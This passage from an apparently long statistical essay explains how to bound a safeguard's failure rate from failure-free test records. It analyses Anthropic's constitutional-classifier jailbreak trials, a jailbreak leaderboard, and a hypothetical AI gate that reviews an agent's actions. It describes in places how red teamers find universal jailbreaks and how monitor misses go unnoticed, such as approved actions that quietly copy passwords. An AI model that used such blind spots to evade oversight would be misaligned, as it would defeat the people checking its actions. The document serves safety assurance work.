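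A correction of this size can determine whether a published test is long enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. If the model does so on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5%. AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 prompts, is therefore large enough if its prompts are approximately independent. If they came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 173 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed.

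### Why the design effect is an approximation

The design effect is exact for the variance of an average, but the upper limit depends on the chance of no failures, which ρ does not determine. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves this for an AI system that attempts a task repeatedly, where the question is whether any attempt succeeds, rather than whether any test fails. It constructs two models that both have an average success rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1. With unlimited attempts, one model solves every task and the other solves 53%. The effective number of attempts incorrectly gives 65% for both.

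The same two models can describe how failures might vary between templates. In one, each template has its own failure rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the parameters for an average p and correlation ρ:

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With ρ = 0.5 this is Beta(p, 1 − p), and the chance that all 20 variants of a template pass is

(1 − p/1) × (1 − p/2) × … × (1 − p/20)

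Raising this to the power of 50, for the 50 templates, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 1.7%.

In the other model, the filter never fails on most templates but fails on about half the variants of the rest, the weak templates. Twenty variants would almost certainly expose a weak template, so the record limits the share of weak templates to 5.8%. The limit on the pfd is about half that, 3.0%.

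Both models have a correlation of 0.5, but one limit is almost twice the other. If variants of a template fail independently once its failure rate is fixed, the model with a few weak templates is the worst case, because no other pattern with the same average and correlation makes a clean record more likely. The design effect's 3.1% is therefore slightly cautious for this record, and a reasonable shortcut for someone who knows ρ.

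### A clean record cannot reveal the correlation

To estimate ρ, testers have to see whether failures cluster in the same templates. With no failures, the observed variance is zero both within and between templates, and the formula for ρ becomes 0/0. A clean record gives no reason to assume a low correlation, because for any given pfd above zero, strongly correlated tests are more likely to produce a clean record than independent ones.

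Testers could instead measure the correlation of something more common than failure. For example, many filters give each message a danger score, and testers could check whether variants of a template get similar scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that such a correlation may not apply to rare failures, because one dataset can have several effective sizes. In one collection of documents, the correlation between rows from the same document was 0.135 for whether a row scored above the median, but 0.027 for whether it scored above the 95th percentile. About 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent rows for the median threshold and 621 for the 95th percentile. According to the paper, the correlation need not be lower for rarer events in other datasets.

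When nobody knows ρ, testers can count templates instead of variants. The 5.8% limit holds however correlated the variants are, because testers could discard 19 variants of each template and still have 50 failure-free tests. But those 50 tests must be independent, and they may not be if one person wrote all the templates from the same list of tricks.

### When each test depends on the one before

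Tests can also be related because of the order in which they run. Salako and Zhao list several ways this can happen in software. Inputs may drift into a range that the program handles badly and stay there for a while. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, which makes further failures more likely. An aircraft's control system may come under growing stress as the weather worsens.

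To represent this, they use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ is higher than x, failures cluster. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. For the overall failure rate to stay at x, the chance of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n clean tests is therefore

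(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

The chance that every test passes is the chance that the first one passes, multiplied for each later test by the chance that a pass follows a pass. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and λ = 0.5, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is 61%, compared with 37% if the tests are independent.

In this model, tests are less correlated the further apart they are. If neighbouring tests have a correlation of 0.5, tests two apart have 0.25 and tests ten apart have 0.001. The upper limit after 1,000 clean tests is therefore 0.6%, much lower than the 3.1% for groups of 20 variants in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

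In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test repeats the first result. The chance of a clean record is then 1 − x for any number of tests, so a thousand tests would be no more informative than one. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

### What the assessor has to believe beforehand

A clean record can't show what λ is, so Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubts about independence in the prior. In one of their two papers, the assessor states a full prior for the pfd, the probability that successive tests are positively dependent, and the probability that they are negatively dependent. Negative dependence means failures tend to alternate with successes, for instance because testers spread a few hard cases among easy ones.

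Few assessors can justify a full prior, and the other paper, on possibly correlated tests, asks for less. Salako and Zhao require only these beliefs:

- a lowest possible value for the pfd, which may be zero
- the probability that the pfd meets an engineering goal, a target stricter than the limit the assessor wants to establish
- the probability of negative dependence
- the probability of positive dependence

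The probability left after the last two goes to independence. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result, as in the reactor case.

### How more clean tests can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao try three beta distributions as full priors, all with a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴. Before testing, the probability that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴ is 60%, 63% or 83%, depending on the prior. The assessor allows a 5% chance of dependence in each direction. For all three priors, confidence at first grows almost as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero even though no test has failed.

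The same happens with partial beliefs. In Salako and Zhao's basic example, the assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is no higher than 10⁻⁴. The table gives the results of their formula for this case, with an assumed 5% chance of positive dependence. In the last column, the assessor is 75% sure that the software has no faults at all, so that its pfd is exactly zero.

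| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | With a 5% chance of positive dependence | Same 5%, but the software may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% | 94% |

The fall in the third column comes from comparing two explanations of the record. The first is that the system has a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and the tests are independent. Such a system would pass 10,000 tests without failure 90% of the time, but a million only 0.005% of the time. The second is that the pfd is just above 10⁻⁴ and the tests are completely dependent, in which case the probability of a clean record is 99.99%, however long the record is. This explanation starts with a probability of only 5%, but as clean tests accumulate, it becomes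 the only one of the two that makes the record likely.

In practice, complete dependence could mean that every test was too easy, or that the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, does not detect failures. If the oracle is broken, a million passes look the same as they would if the system were perfect. An engineer who sees far fewer failures than even a very good system should produce has reason to check the equipment.

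If the software may be free of faults, a good system can also explain a record of any length. Fault-free software passes every test with certainty, so this explanation never loses ground to the pessimistic one. Confidence levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

where θ is the prior probability that the software is fault-free, φ is the prior probability of positive dependence, and b is the limit. With θ = 0.75 and φ = 0.05 this is 94%. It doesn't reach 100% because no number of clean tests can distinguish perfect software from complete dependence.

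Salako and Zhao think that a reactor protection system may be simple enough to be fault-free, and they give this a probability of 70% in their reactor example. They do not expect driverless cars, whose software relies on machine learning, to be fault-free. The same applies to an AI filter that uses machine learning, so its assessor would be in the third column of the table.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). After 100,000 clean tests, Salako and Zhao calculate a 99% upper limit of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for software that may be fault-free, if the tests are independent. For software that can at best reach 10⁻⁵, the limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding a 0.35% chance of positive dependence to the second case raises the limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The increase is this large because a system with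 a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 tests. If the assessor was 70% sure at the start that the system had this pfd, the clean record raises the doubt from 0.35% to more than the 1% that a claim at 99% confidence allows.

A chance of negative dependence makes almost no difference to these results, because a long clean run is evidence against alternating failures. A few failures can help, because a mixed record rules out complete dependence, in which the tests would all have passed or all have failed. Confidence can then approach 100% again, although this takes many more clean tests. This is little help to a reactor operator, who has to repair the software after a failure, but it matters more for an AI filter, which its operator may keep using.

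The falling confidence is a worst case, which an assessor does not have to accept. Each pessimistic explanation is a claim about the test, and other evidence can make it less likely. Engineers can check the oracle separately or review how they generated the inputs, and a lower φ delays the fall. The Klotz model assumes that each result depends only on the one before and that this dependence never changes, so it cannot represent a software update or a seasonal pattern. In other models too, extra tests of the same kind cannot remove a doubt about the tests themselves.

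### When use has a different mix from testing

Now suppose that the 1,000 tests of the filter are independent, but only 10 of them (1%) use a particular disguise, such as spreading a request over several messages. Suppose also that 10% of forbidden requests in real use have this disguise.

Write tᵢ for the share of tests that are of kind i, uᵢ for its share in use, and qᵢ for the probability that the filter fails on it. The pfd in testing is the sum of tᵢqᵢ over all kinds, and the pfd in use is the sum of uᵢqᵢ. If no kind is more than k times as common in use as in testing, each uᵢ is at most ktᵢ, and so

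pfd in use ≤ k × pfd in testing

For this filter, k = 10, so the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. Calculating this limit does not require knowing which kinds of request the filter fails on.

A filter could be almost this bad. With only ten demands of the rare kind, all handled without failure, the upper limit on the failure probability for that kind is 26%, the same as for ten operations without a complication. A filter that missed 26% of the rare requests and blocked everything else would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Its pfd would be 0.26% with the test mix but 2.6% in use.

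The factor k also applies to a limit that already allows for related tests. If the testers used 50 templates and could not rule out complete dependence between variants of the same template, the limit would be 5.8%, and a k of 10 would raise it to 58%.

If a kind of demand never occurs in testing, it has no finite k, and the pfd in use can be at least as high as that kind's share of demands. Attackers who look for whatever a filter misses can deliberately make such demands common.

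Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, turned this idea into a method for planning tests of reactor protection systems. The analyst divides each kind of demand's share of real use by the number of failure-free tests of that kind, takes the largest result, and multiplies it by 3 to get a 95% confidence bound. If the tests have the same mix of demands as real use, this gives the rule of three.

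Their example has 3,000 failure-free tests of five kinds of demand. The rarest kind has six tests, or 0.2%. If real demands have the same mix as the tests, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.1%. If the rarest kind could make up as much as 10.2% of real demands, it would be 51 times as common as in testing, and the approximate limit would be 5.1%. By this approximation, the record is equivalent to only about 59 tests (3,000/51) with the new mix. The exact limit is 4.0%, because six tests are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

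Adding tests of the rare kind can prevent most of this loss. Bishop and Povyakalo add 300, a 10% increase in the total number of tests. The worst case for a shift of ten percentage points towards any one kind is then only 2.3 times the original limit. Adding 300 tests of every kind, 1,500 in all, keeps the limit at the original 0.1% despite such a shift. The extra tests protect only against errors in the original mix, so they don't lower the limit if that mix is right.

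They also criticise a formula that Ehrenberger published in 2013 for the same problem, which adds up the squared share of each kind divided by its number of tests. For the example above, it gives a limit of 0.6%, far below the true 4.0%. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor of 3 for the confidence level.)

### Reweighting old tests

Testers often have many old tests whose mix of demands differs from that in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes reusing these tests by modelling how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Testers sort the tests by kind of demand and weight each one by that kind's modelled share of use divided by its share of the tests.

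The report illustrates the need for this with a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs finds an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs finds 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers would get this figure if they weighted their cat and dog results by the German ratio.

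Reweighting the tests does not change the estimated failure rate for a record with no failures, because a weighted sum of zeros is still zero. If the filter's 1,000 tests were reweighted to make the rare disguise ten times as important, the estimate would still be 0%. The upper limit on the failure rate does change, and according to the report, analysts have to recalibrate the significance levels after reweighting. Bishop and Povyakalo's method does this for a failure-free record. It would raise the filter's limit from 0.3% to about 3%, so an analyst who kept the old limit after reweighting would report one about ten times too low.

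Both methods rely on dividing demands into kinds correctly. If a kind contains both easy and hard requests, its share of the mix can stay the same while the hard ones become more common. The report recommends splitting kinds further until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but says testers can rarely do this systematically. Each split also leaves fewer tests per kind, which raises each kind's limit.

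### Limits for each kind of demand

A low average pfd can hide a high one for a particular group. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. Suppose it fails to detect people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 10⁸, so the system roughly meets the target despite failing twice as often as permitted for people with dark skin. The paper argues that the system should have to meet the target for each group separately.

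The same argument applies to a filter if some forbidden requests are much more dangerous than others. A limit for one kind of request depends only on the clean demands of that kind. To show that the filter misses at most 1% of requests with the rare disguise, testers need 299 clean tests of that disguise. If the disguise appears in 1% of a random sample, they would have to run about 30,000 tests to get that many, so testing it separately takes far fewer tests. Setting a separate 1% limit for each of 50 kinds of request would take 14,950 tests, compared with 299 for a 1% limit on the average miss rate.

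## Anthropic's classifiers: clean records against deliberate attack

The methods so far treat demands as arriving by chance. An AI filter also faces people who look for whatever it misses and keep trying until something works. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has paid outsiders to attack its filters in this way and published the results.

The filters are *constitutional classifiers*, separate AI models that read what users send and what Claude writes back, and block exchanges that seem to give dangerous help. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. A *jailbreak* is a method of getting past safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. *Red teamers* test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks.

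### Three trials

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a trial of a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people and gave them two months to find one method that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. About 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The red teamers spent over 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got Claude to answer all ten questions.

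Anthropic then ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 participants got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline.

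*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later versions. Red teamers attacked the last, the production version, for about 1,736 hours. None found a single method that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. One method did draw answers at that level to at least six of the eight, which Cunningham and colleagues call a high-risk vulnerability.

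| System | Attack effort | Methods that answered every question | Methods that answered most questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 0 | 9 reports with at least 7 of 10 |
| Public demo | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | 1 universal, 1 borderline | not reported |
| 2026 paper: last-generation design | 695,000 queries | 4 | 13 with at least 6 of 8 |
| 2026 paper: classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 | 2 with at least 6 of 8 |
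| 2026 paper: cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 0 | 5 with at least 6 of 8 |
| 2026 paper: production version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 | 1 with at least 6 of 8 |

(In the 2026 rows, the last column includes the methods that answered every question. The two other people who passed all eight levels of the demo did so with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal.)

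Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are too small to confirm that it is more robust. At the last-generation design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of no more than one. No method answered all eight questions, but this is even weaker evidence, since at the last-generation design's rate there would have been a 32% chance of finding no such method.

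### Clean for universal methods but not for single questions

The prototype's record is free of failures only if a failure means one method that answers all ten questions. The prototype failed many times on single questions. More than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. The rule of three does not apply to single questions, so an analyst who cares about them has to estimate a failure rate from the observed failures.

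The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by arguing that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

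This defence works better against some attackers than others. A trained chemist may lack only one piece of information, and in that case a single answer is a complete failure of the filter. The steps are probably not independent either, because a method that gets an answer to one question will often work on similar ones. Attackers can also combine several methods. When Sharma and colleagues took all of each participant's reports together, they found that the most successful participant had got answers to six of the ten questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

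The definition of "universal" has also shifted. Sharma and colleagues require a method to work on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, while Cunningham and colleagues restate this as a majority. Six out of eight is a majority, so by that definition the production version's record contains a universal jailbreak. The record is clean only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight questions.

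One report in the prototype trial seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive a short stretch of text after the filter had flagged it, and they did not count the report as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but for someone who relies on the whole safeguard, it does not matter which part let the text through. Counting the report as a failure would raise the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per participant from 1.6% to 2.6%. Cunningham and colleagues later listed among the lessons of their work that such bugs can act as effective jailbreaks.

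A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The government nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, and the company disabled the model for everyone. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a single narrow jailbreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply a way to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same.

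The record was still clean by Anthropic's definition, but the government considered the same event serious enough to withdraw the model. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreak severity and notes that no agreed scale exists.

### People, hours or messages

Even with an agreed definition of failure, an analyst has to decide what to count as a demand. There are several possible units in a red-team trial, and they give very different limits on the probability of failure.

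| Record without a universal method | Number of units | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, whole trials | 1 | 95% per trial |
| Prototype, active participants | 183 | 1.6% per person |
| Prototype, hours | 3,000 | 0.1% per hour |
| Production version, hours | 1,736 | 0.17% per hour |
| Production version, attempts | 198,000 | 0.0015% per attempt |

The limit per attempt is a thousand times lower than the limit per person, but it covers only a single message, which is a small part of an attack. Red teamers made about 114 attempts an hour on the production version, so the limit per attempt is the hourly limit divided by 114. If they had used a script to send ten times as many messages in the same hours, the limit per attempt would have fallen to a tenth. The evidence would have increased by much less than tenfold, since most of the extra messages would have been variants of earlier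 ones.

A limit of 0.1% per hour still allows a high chance of failure under a realistic amount of effort. Twenty-five people can put in 1,000 hours in a working week, and at a rate of 0.1% per hour they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal method.

Some hours of attack are also more likely to find a flaw than others. The person who found the production version's high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, and 30 newcomers who spent an hour each would probably not have found it. The hour counts are also rough estimates. For the prototype trial, Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated it with participants' own reports, which they say may have made it too high.

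People are a better unit because the danger is that a determined person or group finds a method that works. But the 1.6% limit applies to someone drawn at random from people like the participants, who ranged from experienced contractors to newcomers. If only ten of the 183 were as skilled as the attacker Anthropic worries about, the limit for such an attacker would be 25.9%, and if none were, the record would provide no limit.

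The first row of the table is for someone who wants to know whether another trial of the same size would succeed. There has been one such trial, so n is 1 and the exact limit is 95%.

### Whether the demo refuted the first record

Participants in the demo found a universal jailbreak within days of Anthropic publishing the prototype's clean record. This does not necessarily mean that the first result was wrong.

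The numbers do not support this. The record of 183 people was compatible with any success rate up to 1.6% per person. One of the 339 demo participants (0.3%) found a universal method. At that rate, a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of finding none. If the borderline case counts as a second success, the chance is still 34%.

Given the first record, a success in the second trial was also somewhat more likely than not. With a uniform prior, as in the reactor test, the chance of at least one success is about 50% for another 183 people, as many as in the first trial, and 65% for the 339 in the second. If we count hours instead of people (3,000 in the first trial and 3,700 in the second), the chance is 55%.

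These calculations incorrectly assume that both groups attacked the same system under the same conditions. Before the demo, Anthropic had reworked the prototype to refuse fewer harmless requests. The demo covered only chemical weapons and had eight questions instead of ten. For most of the first trial, participants could resubmit a report once after feedback, while demo participants could use an automated grader as they worked. Demo participants could also read the paper on the first trial, which was already public.

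The two head counts also differ. The first covers people the filter blocked at least three times, and the second covers people who got past at least one question. Anthropic says 13,960 people tried the demo in all, and dividing by that number gives a success rate of 0.007% instead of 0.3%.

Because of these differences, the demo can neither confirm nor refute a limit of 1.6% for the prototype. It does show that a universal jailbreak exists for this kind of filter. Anthropic said in its announcement that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

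### Attackers who learn, choose and share

The demo is good evidence against a constant probability of failure. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the demo, but nobody passed every level in the first five days and four participants did in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants had to work through the levels and learned as they went. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased their effort. A limit on the probability of failure calculated at the end of day five would have applied to less capable attackers than those of day six.

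Attackers also choose the demands they place on a safeguard. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *AI Security Leaderboard*, an independent test for the research organisation FAR.AI. They built attacks by combining known components. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five subjects.

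| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | 0 each | 0 each |

For Gemini, the expert's attacks were about 26 times as likely to be universal as the random ones, although both came from the same set of components. A tester who tried 100 random attacks on Gemini would have had a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreak, and could then have reported a clean record for a model that failed against nearly half of the expert's attacks.

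The zeros for the two Claude models give upper limits of 0.3% for random attacks and 0.6% for attacks this expert would choose. These limits do not cover attackers who adjust each attempt based on the model's last response. Timm and colleagues left such methods out because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

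The grading also made zeros more likely. In a check against human judgement, the automated grader missed 23.6% of harmful answers. If it missed the same share throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of the questions would have scored about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

When attackers share what works, failures stop being independent. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 forbidden requests a day and blocks all of them for 100 days. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the probability that a request succeeds. On day 101 someone posts a universal method online, and most of the next day's 1,000 requests succeed. The record was evidence only about requests from people who did not have the method.

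Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version shows that a clean record can be weak evidence about stronger attackers. In 569,000 queries, no one in the paid programme found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. At the rate found for the last-generation design, the chance of such a result would have been only 4%, so it is the best evidence of progress in the series. But the limit from the paid programme did not apply to experts outside it, who found universal jailbreaks for this version with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

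Government testers have had similar success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, the effort required has risen. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models.

When attackers learn, the effort they need for a first success may be more useful to report than a probability of failure. Timm and colleagues measure this effort in money. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models where they found none, they give only a lower limit on the cost. A clean record can be reported the same way, as evidence that a certain kind of attack takes at least a certain effort. The limit holds only until someone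 finds a cheaper kind of attack.

Anthropic argues that its demo was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. A real attacker has no grader to confirm that an answer is correct, and might have to try out the instructions. A company can also watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filter, and can update it after a successful attack. Before restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the method in the Amazon report. As with repaired reactor software, the thousands of hours of testing before launch are direct evidence only about the older classifier.

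### Clean records from blocking too much

A filter that refused every message would have a perfect record against any attacker. To judge a filter with a clean record, readers therefore also need its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests it blocks.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical. An improved version for the same subjects refused about 1.74%. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the queries from the trial, but no red teamers had targeted it. The prototype's record of no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't extend to the version that Anthropic could sensibly deploy.

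The 2026 production version avoided this problem, flagging 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, in a month-long trial on real traffic. Its record of 1,736 hours without a universal method is more useful to someone choosing a filter than the prototype's longer record, because the production version achieved it while allowing almost all ordinary use.

*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) turns the relation between the two figures into a test method. Its example is software that estimates customers' ages from photographs at a shop's self-service till. Letting a minor buy alcohol is the serious error, while stopping an adult only means that staff have to check their age. The testers run the software on photographs of minors and set the age threshold just above the highest estimate, so that the software stops all of them. They then report the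 share of adults it lets through without a check.

The table gives their results for one trained version of each of two programs, OR-CNN and CORAL-CNN, and adds the exact limit from the surgery section.

| Minors tested, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Adults let through by OR-CNN | Adults let through by CORAL-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 51% | 40% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 28% | 34% |
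| 600 | 0.5% | 28% | 34% |
| 1,550 | 0.19% | 5% | 34% |

Both programs have the same clean record in every row, but with 1,550 minors, OR-CNN achieves it by stopping 95% of adults, which would make it nearly useless in a shop.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than fixing it in advance would. The upper limit still holds if the photographs are independent and the testers adjust only the threshold. The chosen threshold can miss more than a share p of all minors only if all n minors in the test had estimates below the level exceeded by a share p of all minors. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as before.

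When testers raise the threshold until the software misses no minors, a clean record can't distinguish good software from bad, because every program passes. Even a program that assigned ages at random would miss none of the 1,550 minors at a high enough threshold, though on average it would let through only one adult in 1,551. In such a test, only the false-alarm rate shows whether the software works.

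The method is also sensitive to mistakes in the labels. In another dataset, people guessed ages from photographs, and their guesses for one person listed as six years old averaged nearly 43. The recorded age was clearly wrong, but this one entry would have raised the threshold from 29 to 43.

A filter's false-alarm rate can be low on average but much higher for people whose work is closest to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, but the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knowingly accepted many false alarms on biology questions because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

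Timm and colleagues' test could not have detected this kind of over-blocking, because all 360 of their questions were harmful. A model that refused everything would have had the same clean record as Fable 5. To interpret the zero for biology, a reader would also need to know what share of harmless biology questions the same version refused.

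## An AI review gate: from a log to a warranted claim

Without a trial like Anthropic's, the evidence about an AI safeguard is the log of its ordinary work. In this section's hypothetical example, a company lets an AI agent maintain its software. A second AI model, the gate, approves or blocks every action the agent proposes, such as deleting a file or changing who can read a database. The gate has reviewed 12,000 actions, and nobody knows of a hazardous one that it approved. The company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the gate misses at most 1% of hazardous actions.

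### From 12,000 actions to 600 demands

With n = 12,000, the exact bound from the surgery section gives an upper limit of 0.025%, forty times lower than the company needs. But only hazardous actions count as demands. To estimate how many there were, auditors read a random sample of 1,000 actions from the log, both approved and blocked, and judge 50 (5%) to be hazardous. The log therefore contains about 600 demands, which raises the limit to 0.50%, still within the 1% claim.

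When hazards are this rare, small errors by the auditors greatly change the count. If they recognise every hazardous action but also label 2% of the harmless ones as hazardous, a measured share of 5% corresponds to a true share of about 3.1%. The log would then contain 367 demands instead of 600, and the limit would be 0.81%.

### When some misses go unnoticed

Nobody knows of a miss, but there may have been some. If the gate approves a hazardous action, the company finds out only if something visibly breaks or a later check catches it. The probability that the company finds out is the *detection probability*, s. The company estimates s by planting harmless imitations of hazardous actions that the gate wrongly approved. Staff and monitoring tools find 30 of the 50 imitations, so s is about 60%.

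A demand adds a miss to the log only if the gate fails and somebody notices. If p is the pfd, the chance of both is p × s. The chance that n demands leave no miss in the log is therefore

(1 − ps)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p, as for the surgeons, gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

The numerator is the old bound, which now applies only to misses that come to light. Dividing it by s gives the bound for all misses. For 600 demands and s = 0.6, that bound is 0.498% / 0.6, or 0.83%. The rule of three becomes 3/(ns), so these 600 demands give about the same bound as 360 demands whose results are all known.

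To plan ahead, the company can choose a limit p₀ and solve for n, as in the reactor test:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀s)

A 1% claim takes 498 demands without a known miss when s is 0.6, compared with 299 when every miss comes to light.

| Share of misses that come to light | Demands needed for a 1% claim | Agent actions, if 5% are hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 80% | 373 | 7,460 |
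| 60% | 498 | 9,960 |
| 30% | 998 | 19,960 |
| 5% | 5,990 | 119,800 |
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

One way to raise s is to review a random share of the approved actions again. OpenAI does this when monitoring its models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A quick automated screen checks the models' activity first, and a random 5% of what it passes goes on to further review. (Some of the most sensitive activity goes straight to further review.) If that review were the only way to discover the screen's misses, and it never made a mistake, s would be 5%.

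Adding the same kind of check to the hypothetical gate would raise s only from 60% to 62%, because it would find just 5% of the misses that now go unnoticed. To reach 80%, the company would have to review half of all approved actions again.

The company could also avoid estimating s by having auditors read a random sample of the log until they had found 299 hazardous actions. If the gate had blocked all of them, the 1% claim would hold without any assumption about unnoticed misses, as long as the auditors can recognise hazardous actions. They would have to read about 6,000 actions, half of the log.

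### Misses that nobody would ever notice

An average detection probability can be badly misleading. Suppose staff found all 30 of the planted cases that broke something, but none of the other 20, which quietly copied passwords. The average would still be 60%.

Suppose that 40% of real hazardous actions copy passwords, and that the gate approves all of these and blocks everything else. Its pfd is 40%, but its log is certain to show no misses. The formula would still give an upper limit of 0.83%, almost fifty times too low. The formula fails because s has to be the chance of noticing the kind of misses this gate makes, and nobody can tell what kind those are when no misses are known.

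The safe choice is to estimate s separately for each kind of hazardous action and use the lowest value. If staff would notice at least 30% of the misses of every kind, they would notice at least 30% of all misses, whichever kinds the gate tends to miss. The limit for 600 demands would then be 1.7%. In the example, s is zero for copied passwords, so the log sets no limit until the company finds a way to detect them.

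Detection also takes time. If the company typically discovers a miss within three months, it should leave the last three months out of the count, because it may not have discovered all the misses from that period yet.

### A log of blocked actions

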